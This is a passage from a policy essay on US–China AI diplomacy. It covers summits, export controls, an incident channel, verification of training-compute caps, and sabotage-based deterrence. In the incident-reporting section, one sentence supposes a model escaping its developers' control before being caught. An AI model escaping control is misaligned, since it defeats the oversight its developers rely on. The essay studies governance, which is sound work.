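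These gaps would matter even if each side could verify human involvement, because retaliation deters cheating only if both sides agree on what counts as cheating. If the United States accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, China could reply that it had never made such a promise, and other countries would have no text to consult.

### Competition in the same weeks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (Scott, 2026) described the dispute as a threat to the meeting. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers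 were using in cyberattacks.

The United States had also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Mao responded that no one should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups (Zeng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: the two sides remain in communication about the leaders' meeting*, in Chinese).

On October 16, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026).

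Export controls limit what a rival can obtain, whereas arms control would also limit a country's own actions. A government can therefore tighten export controls without breaking any agreement on AI, but the rival will probably see the controls as part of the race.

The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert centralized control over AI. When Trump agreed to the incident channel a year later, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance but is willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental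 dialogue* (2026). If Washington will not accept global rules, the bilateral talks matter more, because the two countries have few other places to agree on limits.

### How regular is the contact?

Axelrod and Keohane argued that cooperation between states benefits from regular dealings and quick feedback. Official contact on AI has only recently become more frequent. The table below lists the Geneva session and the presidential meetings that addressed AI.

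| Meeting | Time since the previous one | Date announced for the next AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | – | None |
| Geneva, May 2024 | 6 months | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | 6 months | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | 18 months | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | 4 months | November 2026 |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | 2 months | None |

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but tariffs may dominate the talks. Reuters reported that the meeting would probably determine the future of the trade truce and planned tariff cuts.

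Regular contact through summits is also fragile because it depends on two particular leaders. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis in September on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability last beyond personal diplomacy. That is a reasonable reading of the September list, but if officials did not hold the November session, they have so far kept to their schedule less well than the presidents have.

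Disputes over other issues have interrupted contact several times. China halted military talks in 2022 and nuclear talks in 2024, both because of Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan again and urged the United States to avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

When AI is linked to the rest of the US–China relationship, a government that cheats on an AI agreement may lose trade concessions too, which gives it more reason to comply. But an unrelated crisis can then end cooperation on AI even if neither side has cheated. In the repeated game, that risk lowers the weight each government gives to future payoffs.

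### Has either side answered restraint with restraint?

US–China talks have produced results in trade. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes six months of mutual de-escalation after the confrontations of spring 2025. The United States eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. In September the leaders extended the trade truce by only two months.

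This resembles tit for tat, with each side returning the other's concession, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. American officials made these concessions to calm a trade war and did not ask China to limit its AI in return. Bessent also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips.

The clearest exchange on AI came at the United Nations in 2024, when China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. The resolutions were not binding, and neither government gave up any capability. There is no public record of one country holding back a military AI program or a frontier model and the other responding in kind.

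Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, argues that seeking security through technological advantage can leave both countries less secure. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, she proposes a more modest start to cooperation, in which the two sides would exchange safety-incident reports, methods for evaluating models, and experience with red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). This follows Axelrod and Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into small steps. The incident channel could become the first such exchange, but only if the two governments define which incidents they must report.

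### Do talks buy China time?

Skeptics of the talks argue that if Washington postpones export controls to protect a dialogue, Chinese companies can use the time to catch up, and Beijing can later leave the talks without having limited anything. Carnegie calls skepticism about official dialogue appropriate and wants the United States to refuse any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. China could use the chips at once, while Washington would have to wait to see whether Beijing kept its promises.

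The record supports this worry only in part. The United States eased some chip controls in the months before the Beijing summit, but it did so as part of a trade settlement. It then tightened controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, so the upcoming meeting did not stop it from acting. None of the talks has required American developers to slow down. The argument would be much stronger against an agreement that paused American development while China's progress remained hard to observe.

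Defenders of the talks reply that even an unproductive meeting yields information. In Geneva, for example, Beijing revealed its priorities by sending diplomats to ask about export controls when the Americans had come to discuss catastrophic risks. Such information is not fully reliable, since each government has reason to exaggerate its concerns or hide how badly it wants a deal. Fearon's work suggests that this kind of uncertainty can prolong bargaining. Still, attendance and the choice of delegates can be harder to fake than a statement about human control. If China sent technical experts to the next session, American officials would have some reason to think its priorities had changed since 2024.

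## Which limits on AI could each side check and enforce?

Any limit the talks produce will last only if each side can notice cheating in time and respond to it. Whether they can depends mostly on what the limit covers, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a change in software.

### What made earlier agreements hold

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity to the present. States are more willing to give up a weapon if it seems horrible or destabilizing and has little military value. An agreement is more likely to work if it draws a clear line, needs few parties, and lets each see whether the others comply. Whether it is legally binding matters little, since states have broken treaties and kept informal understandings. In wartime, states held back mainly because they feared reprisal.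 Nazi Germany, for example, murdered people with poison gas but did not use it against powers that could retaliate with gas.

Two 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union show how much arms control depends on what each side can see of the other's weapons. They froze the number of long-range missile launchers and limited missile defenses. Neither country admitted inspectors, and each relied on its own satellites to count the other's silos, which took a long time to build. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a large, unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location broke the missile defense treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. But the freeze did not limit the warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, and both sides added thousands.

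The Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. American officials had suspicions, but Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect.

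With the payoffs used earlier, detection after 14 years deters cheating only if a government values next year's payoff at more than 95 percent of this year's. Even prompt detection might not have deterred cheating, because the United States could not credibly threaten to respond in kind. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and had little wish to rebuild them.

### Reporting incidents

The new incident channel requires the least of either side. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that it has no means of verification or enforcement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modeled on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. They argue that such forums last when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and give both sides something useful.

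A government can see whether a warning arrived, but often can't tell whether the other side should have sent one. If an AI agent running on American servers attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing would notice that no warning had come. But if a model escaped its developers' control and they caught it before it spread beyond their own systems, Beijing would probably never know. A government that noticed a missing warning would naturally respond by withholding its own.

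That penalty is weak, but the temptation to cheat is usually weak too, because a government whose AI accidentally causes damage abroad wants the other side to know it was not an attack. Incidents that would reveal a secret capability are the hard case, because the rival would most want to hear about them and the government would have most reason to stay quiet.

### Rules of the road for drones

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required American and Soviet ships and aircraft, which had been harassing one another, to keep clear and not simulate attacks. The two navies met every year to go through complaints. China and the United States set up a consultation mechanism in 1998, but FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) judged it inadequate after a confrontation involving an American surveillance ship. The two countries have since added rules for encounters at sea and in the air. According to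 Jiang's *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (2026), officers from both militaries met in Hawaii in May 2026 and reviewed how well the two sides were following these rules.

A 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends amending these agreements to cover uncrewed craft. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* illustrates the gap with a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of a drone. The maneuver would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

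Such rules are fairly easy to check because they govern what a machine does, whatever algorithm controls it. If a Chinese drone boat cuts across an American destroyer's bow, the destroyer's radar and cameras record it. The United States can protest at the next meeting, publish the footage or, at worst, behave the same way. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that a software update can change a machine's behavior quickly, so good conduct in peacetime is weak evidence of what a drone would do in a war.

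Tom Shugart, who wrote the report, thinks the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. If he is right that they would benefit from following the rules without China, then American compliance does not depend on the shadow of the future. That makes the rules a good place to start, but the rules would not limit how many drones either side builds or how it arms them.

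### Human control of weapons

The promise of human control that Bessent described after Shenzhen would be very hard to check. If China let American inspectors into a command post, they might see an officer approve each strike, but the room would look the same if the software fired whenever the officer failed to object within ten seconds. The difference is in the code and the procedure, including how much time officers have and whether their superiors expect them to overrule the machine.

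Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Inspecting the code would confirm compliance only until the next update. It would also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit, and few governments would accept that risk in their nuclear command systems.

The pledge on nuclear launch may hold anyway, because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. That could change if either government came to fear a first strike that would kill its leaders before they could respond.

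The temptation to remove human approval is greater in conventional war, where waiting for it could mean losing to a faster opponent. Even if one side discovered that the other had removed its officers from the decision, it would most likely respond by doing the same. It might also discover this only after fighting had begun, when both sides care less about future cooperation.

Early twentieth-century rules that allowed the use of submarines and bombers in some circumstances but not others collapsed in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans usually did better. A rule that allows AI to act alone in minor military actions but not major ones has the same weakness as the submarine and bomber rules.

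A limit on something visible would be easier to check. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small armed drones could likewise ban all such drones, whether or not they use AI. But such a ban would require each side to give up more, and Washington would probably refuse, given the size of the Pentagon's latest drone request.

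### Caps on frontier training

The most demanding proposals would limit how powerful AI becomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Other proposals set the ban at 10^25 or 10^27.

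*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that states would ideally ban dangerous AI, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write that rule, so a cap on calculations serves as a substitute. Large training runs are easy to notice because they need so many chips. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, while running the finished model takes only a few.

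Those chips need electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what an outsider could see of clusters of different sizes, measured in Nvidia H100 chips.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power use | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
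| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. These results apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips would go undetected.

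Inspectors could also use sales records to follow new chips from the factory, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment and memory they require. Existing chips are harder to trace. Researchers have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. The AI Futures Project, a research group whose "Plan A" calls for a US–China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, thinks investigators could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run if one country could gather them in secret.

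### What happens inside a data center

Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check this. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but they may fail if everyone involved stays loyal or lies well. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

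That work is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device to record a data center's network traffic in a way both sides could trust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit sites now but could not monitor them continuously.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for better devices, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading AI companies, with access to their code, messages and computing records. This would make cheating at those companies much harder, but it would also expose each country's most valuable secrets to the other's inspectors, and the inspectors would not find a project hidden elsewhere. Both governments would have to want a slowdown very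 badly to accept such inspections.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something suspicious ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand a temporary shutdown of the chips in question. Responses to a proven breach include sanctions, export controls and resuming the forbidden training. But the country that cheated may keep much of what it gained. Barnett notes that once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to prove that every copy is gone. The other country's best response may then be to build one too.

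### Why the check gets weaker

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. With the same chips and training time, a forbidden model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about two years at the slowest rate, or seven months at the fastest. A site with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. The treaty could lower its cap to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find many more sites, and much smaller ones.

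Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many small sites, each too small to need monitoring. Barnett suggests watching for unusual data traffic between sites, but a competent adversary might disguise it.

A treaty could try to slow both trends by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. Restrictions on research would still be harder to police than a cap on chips, because developing an important idea doesn't require a power station. For now, Barnett sees some advantage in how few researchers can advance the frontier, since a secret program would have to recruit some of them unnoticed. That advantage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

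### How quickly must a breach come to light?

Suppose the United States and China agree to a training cap, and the payoffs are the same as those used earlier. Each round lasts three months, and each side values a payoff in the next round at 90 percent of the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement is then worth 30 points. The value of cheating depends on how long the other side takes to respond.

| Time until the other side answers | Value of cheating |
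|---|---|
| 6 months | 17.6 |
| 12 months | 23.8 |
| 18 months | 28.7 |
| 24 months | 32.8 |

The cap holds if satellites find a large new data center within weeks and diplomats spend the next few months arguing about it, but a country gains by cheating if it builds a small hidden site that stays secret until a defector reveals it two years later.

These figures assume that the cheating country never gains enough to end the game. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops that assumption and asks how long the trailing country would need to catch up with a leader that has paused. In Gan's scenario, the trailing country is six months behind when both agree to stop. If it cheats immediately, it catches up in 12 months. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7 months. The time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause.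 A 12-month response would come too late in this scenario, even though it appears fast enough in the table.

Gan also finds that, under the assumed payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and a government that feared its rival could gain a decisive advantage would be unlikely to accept that risk. Monitoring costs more as the two sides need more of it, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, still short of the five-year pause that Plan A calls for.

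Gan's figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In the same scenario, a leader that paused and let its rival overtake it would still reach the final milestone first after restarting. If a decisive advantage comes only from reaching that milestone first, the leader has more time to respond.

### Enforcement by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that does not depend on a treaty. A country would sabotage its rival's bid for dominance, covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centers.

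*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence through the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear program and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These show that sabotage is possible, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China could. Saboteurs must also find a project before they can disrupt it, so a data center hidden from inspectors may be hidden from them too.

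*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns of escalation. If developers learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Supporters reply that physical attack is a last resort and that the threat makes both countries somewhat safer by slowing them down. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

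This reply is reasonable as long as the milder forms of sabotage work. Once they stop working, a US president would have to risk nuclear war over an uncertain estimate of what a Chinese data center is doing, and Beijing might well doubt that he would do it. Restarting a paused AI program is a more believable threat. Sabotage is therefore better as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement.

### Does arms control suit AGI?

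In 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a global policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, published an argument that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. One good reason to think so is that AI is useful for almost everything, so states can't ban it the way they banned biological weapons. States are also reluctant to give up a technology before they know what it is worth, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, and AGI might turn out to be worth more than any earlier weapon. Finally, a government can copy a finished model far more easily than a missile.

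An agreement need not define or count AGI. Cold War negotiators limited silos and launchers because they could see them, and a training cap would similarly limit chips and data centers. It would also leave both countries free to use the AI they already have.

The comparison with silos is imperfect because developers need less and less computing power to train the same model, while the equipment needed to launch a missile did not shrink in the same way. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could last indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to keep track of the most advanced systems while governments prepare defenses against them.
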